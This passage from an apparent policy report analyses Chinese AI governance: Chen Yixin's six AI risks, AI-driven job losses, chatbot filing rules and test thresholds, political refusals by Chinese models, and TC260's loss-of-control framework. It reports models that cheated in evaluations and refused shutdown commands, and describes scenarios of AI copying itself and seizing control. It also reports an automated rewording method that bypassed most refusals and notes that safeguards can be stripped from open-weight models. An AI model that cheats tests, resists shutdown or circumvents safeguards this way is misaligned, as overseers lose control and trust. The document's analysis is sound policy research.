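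This is a problem for Tegmark's claim that China would hold back even without an American rival, since most of the dangers Chen describes would shrink or disappear without one. It is much less of a problem for the argument that Beijing might accept a joint slowdown. Suppose, with the same invented numbers as before, that foreign systems account for 5 of the 6 points of risk from AI and Chinese systems for only 1. If an agreement still cut both by two-thirds, the total risk would be 7 points under the agreement and 8 under racing. Slowing alone would look even worse than before, at more than 14 points instead of 13. Domestic controls would also matter less. Even if they removed all the risk from Chinese systems, racing would still carry 7 points of risk, the same as the agreement.

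An agreement to slow training would leave Mythos and every other existing model in place, so it could only limit how much worse the hacking threat became. It might also make the fourth risk permanent by freezing the American lead. An official who took his essay seriously would therefore probably want the United States to slow down first, or by more, and Washington would have little reason to agree.

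Chen's job may also explain why he puts so much weight on foreigners. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026), a summary of his April essay in *Qiushi*, lists six threats to China as a whole: foreign-backed subversion, coercion by a dominant power, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. All six are things an adversary does. A minister who sees the world this way would describe AI as an enemy's weapon whatever the engineers told him. Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which a hostile user could download and turn against the Party, but Chen's list omits this risk.

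### What Chen wants to do about them

Chen's first remedy is Party leadership. UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」* quotes his principle that the Party manages the internet and data, and his wish to turn Party leadership into effective governance of AI. He then asks government departments to work together and build AI security into their other security work.

Chen then proposes a national platform to supervise AI security, with better monitoring, early warnings and regular guidance for companies and officials on avoiding risks. He also wants more research into where AI is heading and what dangers new technology may bring. He describes the purpose of this research as finding and fixing weaknesses, though it could in principle persuade the leadership that more capable models were too dangerous to build.

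His remedies also include developing more AI, along with the inputs needed for larger training runs. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, he calls for intensive research on the basic principles of AI, computing chips, development frameworks and application software. He also wants China to speed up work on shared pools of data and on the network that sends computing work from the crowded east to data centres in the west.

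Chen did not propose slowing AI, even though his fifth risk, that technology moves faster than the law, might suggest it. Instead, China Daily reported, he asked for faster progress on legislation covering the research, development, application and oversight of AI. A law on research and development could one day limit training. But in the same essay Chen said that China firmly opposed "technological barriers", and he wanted countries to share their achievements openly.

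### Jobs and social stability

Chen's list omits unemployment, although it is the domestic danger most closely tied to social stability. His ministry had said in November 2023 that AI could efficiently replace some human labour and so affect economic, social and even political security, according to Global Times' *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape*.

The labour market was fragile before AI began to affect it. *China's workers losing jobs due to rapid AI rollout* (2026), which summarises reporting by Amy Hawkins of the Guardian, cites a think tank's estimate that 320 million people would be in flexible employment in 2026. That is about 44 per cent of the workforce, and twice the number in 2019. When the property and private education industries shrank, many of their workers lost better jobs and turned to driving for ride-hailing apps. Driverless taxis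 now threaten that work.

Baidu's Apollo Go service in Wuhan is one of the world's largest trials of driverless taxis. A taxi driver there said his income had fallen by about 40 per cent since the service began in 2022, according to Newsbeast's *Εφιάλτης για εκατομμύρια εργαζόμενους*. Drivers protested in 2024, but censors removed the news so quickly that nobody outside knows how many took part. Another driver said Apollo Go would never have reached the market if the state had really taken people like him into account. His remark suggests why the issue is delicate for the Party. Because the government promotes AI, workers who lose their jobs to it can blame the government, rather than just a company, as they could if their employer had failed.

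In March 2026 dozens of the cars stopped in the middle of the road, leaving passengers stuck for hours. Baidu's fleet came off the streets for several months, and the driver's income recovered. The Straits Times' *China wants more robots but not fewer workers* reported in May that the central government had also stopped issuing new robotaxi licences. Both steps helped the drivers, but they were taken because of a technical failure, and the protest two years earlier had led to neither.

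Office and creative workers are also losing work to AI. By 2025, microdramas, which are serials made for phones in episodes of about a minute, had created some 700,000 jobs in China. In February 2026 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, launched a video model called Seedance 2.0. According to Mint's *China's AI drive threatens the world's largest workforce*, producers could then finish a series in days instead of weeks and cut costs by up to 90 per cent. One actor's daily pay fell by half and his bookings dried up, and many of his colleagues left to sell insurance or deliver food.

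Chinese courts have given some protection to people in this position. Wang (2026) reports in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that one court found a company had broken the law by firing an employee on the grounds that AI had taken his job. Other courts have awarded compensation to office workers whose employers replaced them with AI. The rulings make such dismissals more expensive, but they don't help the actor, who lost bookings rather than a permanent post, or a graduate whom a company never hires.

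It is hard to tell how frightened Chinese workers are of AI. Wang cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69 per cent of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States. But someone can expect AI to benefit the country and still fear for their own job. Wang also warns against taking the figure at face value, because the authorities have censored articles critical of AI, including some that warned it would lower the quality of creative work. The authorities tolerate worries about lost jobs when writers present them as a matter of responsible governance.

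Wang's account also gives a reason to doubt that job losses will soon endanger Party rule. Since 2012 the authorities have crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. People may complain online about losing work, but no independent union can turn their complaints into a campaign. Repression is therefore an easier way for the Party to contain labour protest than giving up a technology. But it leaves the grievance in place, which may be why the government has begun to address the job losses themselves.

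### Slower deployment

The government's tone changed in 2026. Technology analyst Selina Xu said Beijing had been very positive about AI after the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek in 2025, but that its new guidelines put far more emphasis on using AI to support employment. *Κίνα: Η AI θα κόψει τις δουλειές* (Oikonomikos Tachydromos, 2026) also quotes a government pledge to address the effects of AI and other new technologies on jobs.

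The measures became more specific during the year. The government's five-year plan, released in March, says the country must prevent large-scale unemployment. In April a cybersecurity regulator published a draft that asked developers not to use AI in order to replace workers. Tom Nunlist of Trivium China told The Straits Times that Chinese AI regulation had never included such a request before. The request would be hard to enforce, since a company can nearly always say its goal was to cut costs or improve a service.

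On 23 October the State Council, China's cabinet, went further and told local governments to be careful about how widely and how fast they bring AI into industries that employ many people. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, considers it new for a body with that much authority to call so unequivocally for slower adoption. But he says the government still strongly favours spreading AI. People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, has been presenting data labelling, AI video production and the training of industrial robots as promising new jobs.

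The October guidelines are the clearest evidence so far that worry about social stability can lead Beijing to slow the use of AI in particular industries. A city can limit the number of driverless taxis, and Qingdao restricts unmanned vans to off-peak deliveries. National rules still require a human to keep their hands on the wheel of a lorry that can nearly drive itself. Officials can protect drivers in these ways without slowing the laboratories that train frontier models.

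Officials have less control over the pace of job losses in microdramas than in taxis. Baidu has to put each extra robotaxi on the road, and officials can stop it at any point, whereas Seedance reached the whole microdrama industry as soon as ByteDance released it, and people lost their work within months. If future models can do most office jobs, mass layoffs might follow a release too quickly for local governments to manage. Fear of unemployment would then give the Party a reason to care about which models companies build. Even so, Beijing could keep a finished model off the market or license it only for certain uses. Officials would favour slower training only if they believed they could not hold such a model back once it existed, perhaps because foreign competitors or open-weight copies would spread it anyway.

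Foreign models complicate the argument about jobs less than the argument about hacking, because an American model cannot easily replace Chinese office workers if the authorities block access to it. American AI could have a larger effect on Chinese jobs through trade. If it made American factories much cheaper to run, Chinese exporters would have to automate or lose orders, and their workers would suffer either way.

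### Why the Party may want automation anyway

China is ageing fast, and Mint reports that the Party sees a clear long-term need for AI to make up for a shortage of workers. In Qingdao, many of the drivers whom unmanned vans might displace are in their sixties. Few young people want the job, which pays poorly and involves heavy lifting and driving small three-wheeled vehicles that tip over easily. An executive at Neolix, which runs the vans, says the city authorities are not worried that the vans will cause unemployment. Officials in the surrounding province of Shandong want as many as 15,000 such vehicles on the road by the end of 2027.

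Weak growth also gives the government reason to welcome anything that raises output per worker. But Cai Fang, an economist at a leading state think tank, thinks higher output per worker may not be enough to restore growth. In his view, AI tends to destroy jobs sooner than it creates them, and to destroy more than it creates. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Economic Singularity* that Cai also expects lost jobs and a worse distribution of income to hold back growth itself. If factories produce more while households earn less, companies will struggle to sell what they make, which would be a serious problem in a country that already has trouble getting its people to spend.

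The disagreement is partly about timing. The shortage of workers will get worse over decades, but the drivers in Wuhan and the actors in microdramas are losing income now. An official who accepted Cai's argument would want offices and factories to adopt AI more gradually, but could still want Chinese laboratories to build the best models they can, so that AI is ready to make up for the shortage later.

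## What do China's content and registration rules control?

Chinese officials can keep a finished model off the market under a series of rules that the CAC, often with other ministries, has issued since 2022. Because they have this power, they have less reason to stop a laboratory from training the model.

### From video feeds to AI companions

The series began with provisions on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), the provisions apply to anyone who uses an algorithm to push online information to users in China. That includes news feeds, short-video apps, search rankings and shopping sites. Providers must let users turn off personalised recommendations, and may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonable prices.

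Providers must also complete a security assessment and a filing if their algorithm has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", which roughly means that it could sway what people think or help them act together. China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* suggested that regulators might apply the phrase to services such as forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos and webcasts.

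The CAC has kept this trigger in later rules, and it does not depend on how capable a model is. A modest model behind a popular chat app would probably meet it, but a far more powerful model used to design chips inside a single company would not.

Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023. They cover software that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people, so they may apply to a short-video platform, an AI dubbing tool or a virtual pop star. They also extend the filing duty to companies that supply the technology for someone else's app, if the same trigger applies.

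The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023 and remain the main rules for chatbots. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, according to the English text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values". It may not incite subversion or separatism, harm the nation's image or spread false information. Providers are legally responsible for the content as its producers, and those that meet the opinion-or-mobilisation test must complete an assessment and a filing. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it.

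Since September 2025, labelling rules have required a visible mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden mark and warn users when they find it. The rules work better against careless users than against determined forgers, who can use a foreign tool or remove the marks.

The newest rules cover human-like AI services, such as chatbots that play a friend or a romantic partner. They took effect in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest. The draft the CAC circulated in December 2025 applied to services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It required providers to tell users they were talking to a machine, to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. It also required an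 assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were going to disable custom human-like agents as the final rules approached. That would take a product away from users, but the companies could keep improving the models behind it.

The CAC also acts against services already on the market. Merits & Tree's digest reports that by July 2026 the regulator had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI.

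### How a chatbot gets permission to launch

A Chinese company that has trained its own model and wants to offer it to the public as a general chatbot has to file, because a chatbot that millions of people consult could influence public opinion. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists what the company must show.

The company tests its training data and its model, or hires an outside agency to do it. It then writes a report recording whether it meets each requirement, with evidence for each. The evidence includes the list of keywords it uses to catch forbidden content and the questions it used to test the model. The company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of checking legality sign the report, though one person may sign in two of these roles.

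The company submits the report when it files through its local cyberspace office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Regulators can refer to TC260's requirements when making their own judgement. Under the 2023 measures, they can also make a provider explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how the algorithm works.

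A company that falls short on some points may still submit its report if it explains the failure and how it plans to fix it. So the pass marks are less rigid than they look, and officials can be strict with one firm and lenient with another.

If a model's developer has already filed it, a company that builds an app on that model can skip filing and just register with the local regulator. But TC260 does not allow a public service to run on a third party's unfiled model. In practice this rules out most foreign models, which protects the Party from their answers and also protects Chinese developers from competition.

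After launch, the company must employ enough monitors for the size of the service, update its keyword list at least once a week and repeat its own assessment after any important upgrade. Under the 2024 requirements, it must also take measures such as suspending a user who enters forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day.

The register has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Local regulators had registered another 435 apps or functions. Digital Policy Alert counted 48 more filings in January and February 2026 and 72 in March and April. By the end of April, the totals were 868 filed services and 530 registered apps.

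These totals show that hundreds of companies can get through the process, but not how long each one waited or how many gave up or changed their product. Most of the 868 are presumably far from the frontier, so the count is better evidence of how widely AI is spreading than of how fast the leading laboratories are moving.

### What the tests measure

TC260's requirements became the basis of a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which kept nearly the same numbers and took effect on 1 November 2025.

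| Test | 2024 requirements | 2025 national standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Reject any source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | Same |
| Training data, checked by hand | At least 4,000 samples, at least 96% acceptable | Same, for each type of data, such as text or images |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data, at least 98% acceptable | Same, for each type of data |
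| Bank of test questions | At least 2,000, updated monthly | Same, covering every language and type of output the service offers |
| Model's answers | At least 1,000 questions for each of three methods (people, keywords, classifiers), at least 90% acceptable | At least 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software, at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more, at least 95% refused | Same |
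| Questions it should answer | At least 300 from a bank of 500 or more, at most 5% refused | Same |

"Acceptable" means free of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of socialist values, such as subversion, separatism and harm to the country's image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, matter when a service gives medical advice, controls machinery or does other sensitive work.

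A pass mark of 90 per cent allows 100 bad answers in every 1,000, but the test applies to what the model produces before any other software has processed it. The provider also has to screen what users type, and it can add filters that catch bad answers before users see them. If those filters stopped nine in ten of the bad answers, a model that only just passed would show users a bad answer to about one test question in a hundred. Ordinary users would see far fewer, because most of them are asking about things like homework or recipes.

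The requirement in the last row of the table prevents a company from passing with a model that avoids politics. The questions the model should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so the developer has to train it to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is harder than blocking a list of words. But the company writes the questions itself, and the 2025 standard suggests tuning a model on questions known to produce risky answers and then retesting it. A firm with competent engineers should therefore be able to pass.

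Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu helped draft the 2024 requirements, and DeepSeek helped draft the national standard. Companies that help write the requirements they must meet are unlikely to write ones that would stop them from building better models.

Only one sentence of the 2024 requirements deals with more extreme dangers. It says providers should be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and should watch for its use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. But TC260 set no test or pass mark for these dangers, and none of them is on the list of 31 risks. TC260 deals with loss of control separately, in its AI Safety Governance Framework.

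### How the 2023 draft changed

The CAC's first attempt to regulate chatbots, a draft from April 2023, was much stricter than the final text and differed from it on each of these subjects. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) translates the draft.

| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Article 2: developing and using generative AI products, and serving the public | Article 2: serving the public, with an exemption for research and internal use |
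| Accuracy of output | Article 4: content must be "true and accurate" | Article 4: providers take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Quality of training data | Article 7: providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Article 7: providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Assessment and filing | Article 6: before any service to the public | Article 17: only for services that could shape opinion or mobilise people |
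| Forbidden output | Article 15: prevent it from recurring within three months, by retraining or similar methods | Article 14: stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report it, with no deadline for retraining |
| Users' identity | Article 9: users must give their real identity | No equivalent article |
| Penalties | Article 20: suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Article 21: suspension, with no fines beyond those in other laws |

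No developer could have met the accuracy requirement in the draft. A language model produces text that is likely to follow from what came before, and it sometimes invents facts that sound right. Developers also couldn't guarantee the truth of training data collected from the internet. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead China publishes interim generative AI measures* describes the change from the draft as a move from prescribing results to setting a standard for the process. A provider can now comply by making a serious effort to reduce errors.

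The retraining deadline would have interfered more directly with development. Developers normally improve a model on their own schedule, but the draft would have given them three months to adjust it after a forbidden answer, even if they were about to replace it. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) points out that firms would have paid to keep correcting old models as well as new ones, and that the burden would have been especially heavy for open-source developers. A commentator quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2023) called the deadline potentially "a daunting challenge". The final measures still mention retraining as a way to correct a model, but a company can choose another.

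The final measures relaxed some requirements less than it seemed. They no longer held providers responsible for the legitimacy of their training data's sources (Library of Congress, 2023), but Article 7 still requires providers to use data and models from lawful sources. The measures contain no fines of their own, but regulators can still punish providers under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes.

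Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, attribute several of the changes to feedback from companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes linked to MIIT. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies, including the NDRC, MIIT and MOST, joined it in issuing the final version. Sun and Zeng say that those three, rather than the CAC, would be responsible for promoting AI. New articles encouraged work on chips and algorithms and the sharing of computing power and data. The bureaucracies that Lee places on the side of speed had evidently won substantial concessions in three months, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

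### The exemption for research

Article 2 of the final measures matters most for whether the rules slow training. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size, run it on its own servers and let its engineers use it to write code for the next model, all without filing it under these measures. It has to file when it wants to offer the model to the public.

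The draft's scope may have been closer to the final text's than the English translation suggests. DigiChina's translation has the draft covering research and development as well as services to the public. The Chinese sentence can also be read as covering only those who both develop or use generative AI products and offer a service to the public with them. On that reading, the CAC never meant to regulate pure research, and the final text only made this clear. Either way, when companies asked at what point the rules applied, officials said at public release.

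The exemption may also cover models supplied to businesses. The draft had left unclear whether the rules would apply to a model licensed to a single company for its own use. Sun and Zeng report that an expert opinion on the CAC's public WeChat account supported exempting internal use, and also the supply of the technology from one exempt organisation to another. So a laboratory might be able to sell a powerful model to manufacturers, for example, before it has a chatbot that can safely answer questions about Tiananmen Square. It would still have to check the earlier rules on algorithms and deep synthesis, which have no such exemption for services to businesses.

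The rules do affect one part of training, the choice of data. A developer cannot easily remove forbidden material from a trained model, so a company that hopes to launch a chatbot has to clean its data before training. The 2024 requirements also barred providers from training on information that China blocks, though the corresponding section of the 2025 standard has no such clause. These limits apply to the content of the data and not to the size of the model, so a company that has cleaned its data can train as large a model as its chips allow.

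The legal scholars Zou and Zhang likewise say the measures target the risks of public-facing services, particularly risks to content safety. A future law could cover more than public-facing services. Sun and Zeng note that a model law proposed by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, does not appear to share the focus on the public. In July 2026 the NDRC spoke of speeding up work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree's digest.

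### The chatbots that waited in 2023

The best evidence that these rules can slow the technology itself comes from the months before they took effect. Baidu presented ERNIE Bot in March 2023 and opened it to invited testers, but the general public could not use it freely until the end of August. In the meantime, Chinese companies did not know whether the final rules would require perfect accuracy or retraining every few months.

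Such a delay can slow training as well as release, because a company with fewer users has fewer conversations to improve its model with and less revenue to spend on chips. Uncertainty may do even more harm. An investor might reasonably have refused to fund a larger model in May 2023, when the draft suggested that nobody could launch one legally.

Baidu, at least, kept training models, announcing the stronger ERNIE 3.5 in June, while most people were still waiting for the first version. It presented ERNIE 4.0 in October, less than two months after the public launch. Baidu's progress does not show what happened to other companies, and a small start-up without its advertising income could have found the wait much harder. Baidu may also have had its own reasons to limit access at first, such as a shortage of computing power.

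The timing suggests that companies were mainly waiting for the government to finish the rules. Eleven companies had approval within three weeks of the measures taking effect, though Sun and Zeng say it was unclear whether all of them had to file or whether some filed to be safe. The wait came from making new rules, so it would happen again if the government rewrote them from scratch, but it does not happen with every new model.

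### What Chinese models refuse

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) measured political refusals in detail across ten models, including four from American companies and four from Chinese ones (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi).

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, covering 18 topics in twelve versions each. A request could be set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, could support or oppose the government, and could involve either expressing an opinion or organising other people. Only the city names and the word for the government changed between settings, so if a model helped with a petition in Atlanta but not with the same one in Shanghai, the difference was due to the Chinese setting.

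The Chinese models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, compared with 24 per cent of those set abroad and 29 per cent of those set in invented places. The American models refused 23 per cent of the requests about China and almost none of the rest. In one case, Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user towards official channels.

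The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on whether it criticised the government. The models refused 60 per cent of requests to mobilise others and 33 per cent of those that only expressed an opinion. Even when the activity supported the government, the refusal rate rose from 24 to 54 per cent if it involved mobilising people. Similarly, whether a service must file depends partly on whether it could mobilise society.

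The experiment does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and their developers' choices, and the American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In a broader comparison, Liu and colleagues checked whether the gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was wider for harmful political requests than for other harmful ones. They found a difference of 18 percentage points, but with only eight models it could easily have been chance, and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models. Another 2026 study they cite, by Pan and Xu, found that Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests substantially more often than foreign ones.

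The Chinese models also refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, which is stricter than preventing protest would require. This may be because developers have more to fear from a bad answer than from an unnecessary refusal. The 5 per cent limit on unnecessary refusals may do little to change this, because companies choose the test questions and can leave out requests for help with criticism.

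Refusals in English also give an incomplete picture. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models evaded requests more often, for instance by giving heavily qualified answers. Evasions made up 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. The gap between requests about China and requests about other countries was roughly 20 percentage points in Chinese, compared with 62 in English.

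Determined users can get around many of the refusals. In a separate test with 144 requests, a program reworded each refused request up to 64 times. It got answers to about three-quarters of the English requests that the Chinese models had first refused, although Liu and colleagues call these results preliminary. An ordinary user of a Chinese app would have a harder time, because providers are supposed to suspend an account when they detect repeated attempts to obtain forbidden content. A user with enough skill can also alter an open-weight model after release to remove the developer's restrictions altogether.

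That may be good enough for the Party. Its internet controls have never stopped everyone, and a barrier that deters most people will keep a chatbot from becoming a common tool for organising protests.

### Does compliance make models worse?

Chinese developers seem to comply by making their models refuse some political requests, rather than by building models that know little about politics. Liu and colleagues asked four Chinese models to say whether a request involved organising people, without carrying it out. Doubao refused to classify some of the items, but the other three correctly recognised political criticism as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time. Even so, they often refused to carry out such requests. This suggests that developers can restrict what a model does without removing what it knows. The experiment did not test whether the restrictions make the model worse at mathematics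 or programming.

The checks themselves should take little work compared with training. As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running it takes about two. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters and first passes every token through a filter model with one billion. Filtering takes 2 billion operations per token and training takes 600 billion, so the filter adds about a third of 1 per cent to the computation. The manual checks are a smaller task still. If each sample took a minute, one person could read 4,000 pieces of training data in about 67 hours.

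This calculation leaves out lost data. Because the 5 per cent limit applies to a whole source, a provider has to drop a forum in which 6 per cent of the posts break the rules, even if the rest contains excellent technical discussion. The calculation also leaves out the engineers who tune the model's answers, the lawyers, the monitors and any weeks spent waiting for an official to reply. All this would burden a start-up more than Alibaba. But the political test is no harder for larger models, so the burden should shrink as a share of the budget as models grow.

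China's content and registration rules have not prevented a mass market for generative AI. Cao (2026), in *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*, reports that China had 602 million users in December 2025, up 142 per cent in a year. The number might have been higher without the rules.

If compliance began to hold companies back, regulators might choose not to enforce the rules. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, doubts whether regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

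## What do Chinese authorities mean by AI escaping control?

TC260, which wrote the content tests for chatbots, covers loss of control in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it first published in September 2024 and has revised every September since. Chinese leaders now use some of the same language, and regulators have applied it to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf.

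### What the word covers

"Loss of control" translates the Chinese word *shikong*. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the word in Chinese writing on AI. Its author, Li Qiang, who teaches military law, proposes defining an AI system as out of control if it does not work towards the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

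This definition is broad. If a company tells an AI agent to buy ten printers and the agent orders a thousand, the agent has departed from its owner's goal and so meets the definition, even if an employee cancels the order a minute later. A system that hides copies of itself on other people's computers so that nobody can shut it down also meets it. The company can solve the printer problem with a spending limit. Only a danger like the second could give the Party the motive that Musk and Tegmark describe.

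Chinese documents also use *shikong* for other problems. In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 applied it to failures that follow misuse or an outside attack, in fields such as self-driving cars. In version 2.0, it wrote about losing control of knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists might get this knowledge from a model. In that case, the danger comes from a user whom the model obeys. So an official who warns about *shikong* may not be talking about rogue AI.

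### How the framework changed

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, under ethics, after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. It describes in one sentence how a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans.

The remedies that version 1.0 proposed for ethical risks would do little about a system that had already copied itself elsewhere. TC260 recommended filtering training data to prevent discrimination and adding emergency controls for AI in important sectors such as government and infrastructure.

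By September 2025, TC260 thought AI had advanced "beyond expectation", according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). In version 2.0 of the framework, the loss-of-control scenario begins with a sudden, unforeseen leap in intelligence. The AI then acquires resources, copies itself and competes with people for control.

The leap makes testing less reassuring. When models improve gradually, testers can notice a worrying ability while it is still weak and prepare for the next model. But test results from one model are a poor guide to the next if it improves suddenly, and a dangerous model may exist before anyone knows to look for it. An official who expected this would have some reason to slow training, but TC260 responded with more safeguards instead.

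It also added a fifth governing principle, which CNA translates as "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In the passage Tsinghua CISS quotes, the aim is to prevent risks that could threaten "the survival and development of humanity". An appendix on trustworthy AI calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework's preface says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models learn and improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what people can foresee and control.

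This worry is about pace, so it bears more directly on a slowdown than a general warning about powerful AI does. But a page later the drafters repeat version 1.0's instruction to make AI innovation the first priority.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition on loss of control | AI acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control | A sudden leap in intelligence comes first | The preface adds AI that improves itself |
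| Governing principles | Four, none about loss of control | A fifth, on preventing loss of control | Same five subjects |
| Risk categories | Inherent in the technology; arising from its use | Adds "derivative" risks to society and the environment | Same three |
| Grading | Proposes grading AI systems | Five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious | Keeps an appendix on grading |
| Main new remedies | Registration, testing, emergency plans | Emergency switches, regular tests for loss of control | A management scheme for AI agents |

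Version 3.0 also discusses real incidents in which models cheated in evaluations and refused commands to shut down, according to OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a South Korean commentary. These incidents are harder to dismiss as science fiction than the earlier scenario of a self-aware machine.

Since version 1.0, TC260's framework has also listed foreign export restrictions among AI's inherent safety risks, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. On this view, American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe. This would complicate negotiations over a slowdown. If a negotiator proposed limiting China's chip supply to slow training, Beijing could reply that its own safety experts list such restrictions as a hazard.

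### What legal force does the framework have?

The framework is not legally binding. The CAC called it a "technical document" of the committee in its notice on version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

The framework can still lead to binding rules. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare it to the voluntary AI risk framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 came out, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

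Which of these ideas the authorities make binding first is some evidence of their priorities. Standards for labelling AI-generated content took effect within a year of version 1.0, when loss of control was still covered only by guidance. Sheehan and Singer likewise find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect this to change. But the order may also reflect how much easier labelling is to regulate, since an inspector can see whether a video carries a label, while researchers everywhere are still working out how to tell whether a model would deceive its operators.

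### How the language reached Xi

The demand for human control is older than the framework. In September 2021, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan considers this the first hint that worries about frontier AI safety had entered Chinese policy discussion, but notes that the norms came from a single ministry and had little legal weight.

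Senior leaders had long wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks "controllable" in their speeches mostly referred to national security and to China's sovereign control over the technology. A country that depended on American chips and software could not call its AI controllable in this sense, even if the models always followed instructions, and would need to build more AI at home to fix that.

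The July 2024 plenum called for AI safety oversight without making clear which meaning the leadership had in mind. Xi used the older phrase again in April 2025, when he told a Politburo study session on AI that the technology must be safe, reliable and controllable. He also called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, which would be as useful against widespread deepfakes as against a rogue model.

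Xi was more specific in July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to NDTV, he said that AI should "always remain under human control", almost exactly what the ministry's experts had written five years earlier. He also asked the authorities to pay close attention to AI's intrinsic and derivative risks. Those are two of TC260's three categories, so Xi's speechwriters probably knew the committee's classification.

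The foreign ministry uses the same language. On 15 September 2026, the day after TC260 released version 3.0, spokesman Guo Jiakun said China took AI's inherent and secondary risks seriously. He called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026) reports that he cited the new framework as part of China's efforts.

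Within five years, Xi Jinping was publicly using a phrase that came from an advisory committee. This is decent evidence that the leadership regards loss of control as a legitimate worry. It is much weaker evidence of what the leadership would give up to prevent it, since Xi can call for human control and faster development in the same speech without having to choose between them.

### Rules for AI agents

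Regulators have gone furthest with agents, because an agent can do damage without being very intelligent. In the May 2026 policy, they ask developers to improve their ability to detect and block misbehaviour by agents, intervene when it happens and recover afterwards. They also say that users should know what an agent decides on its own and should keep the final say.

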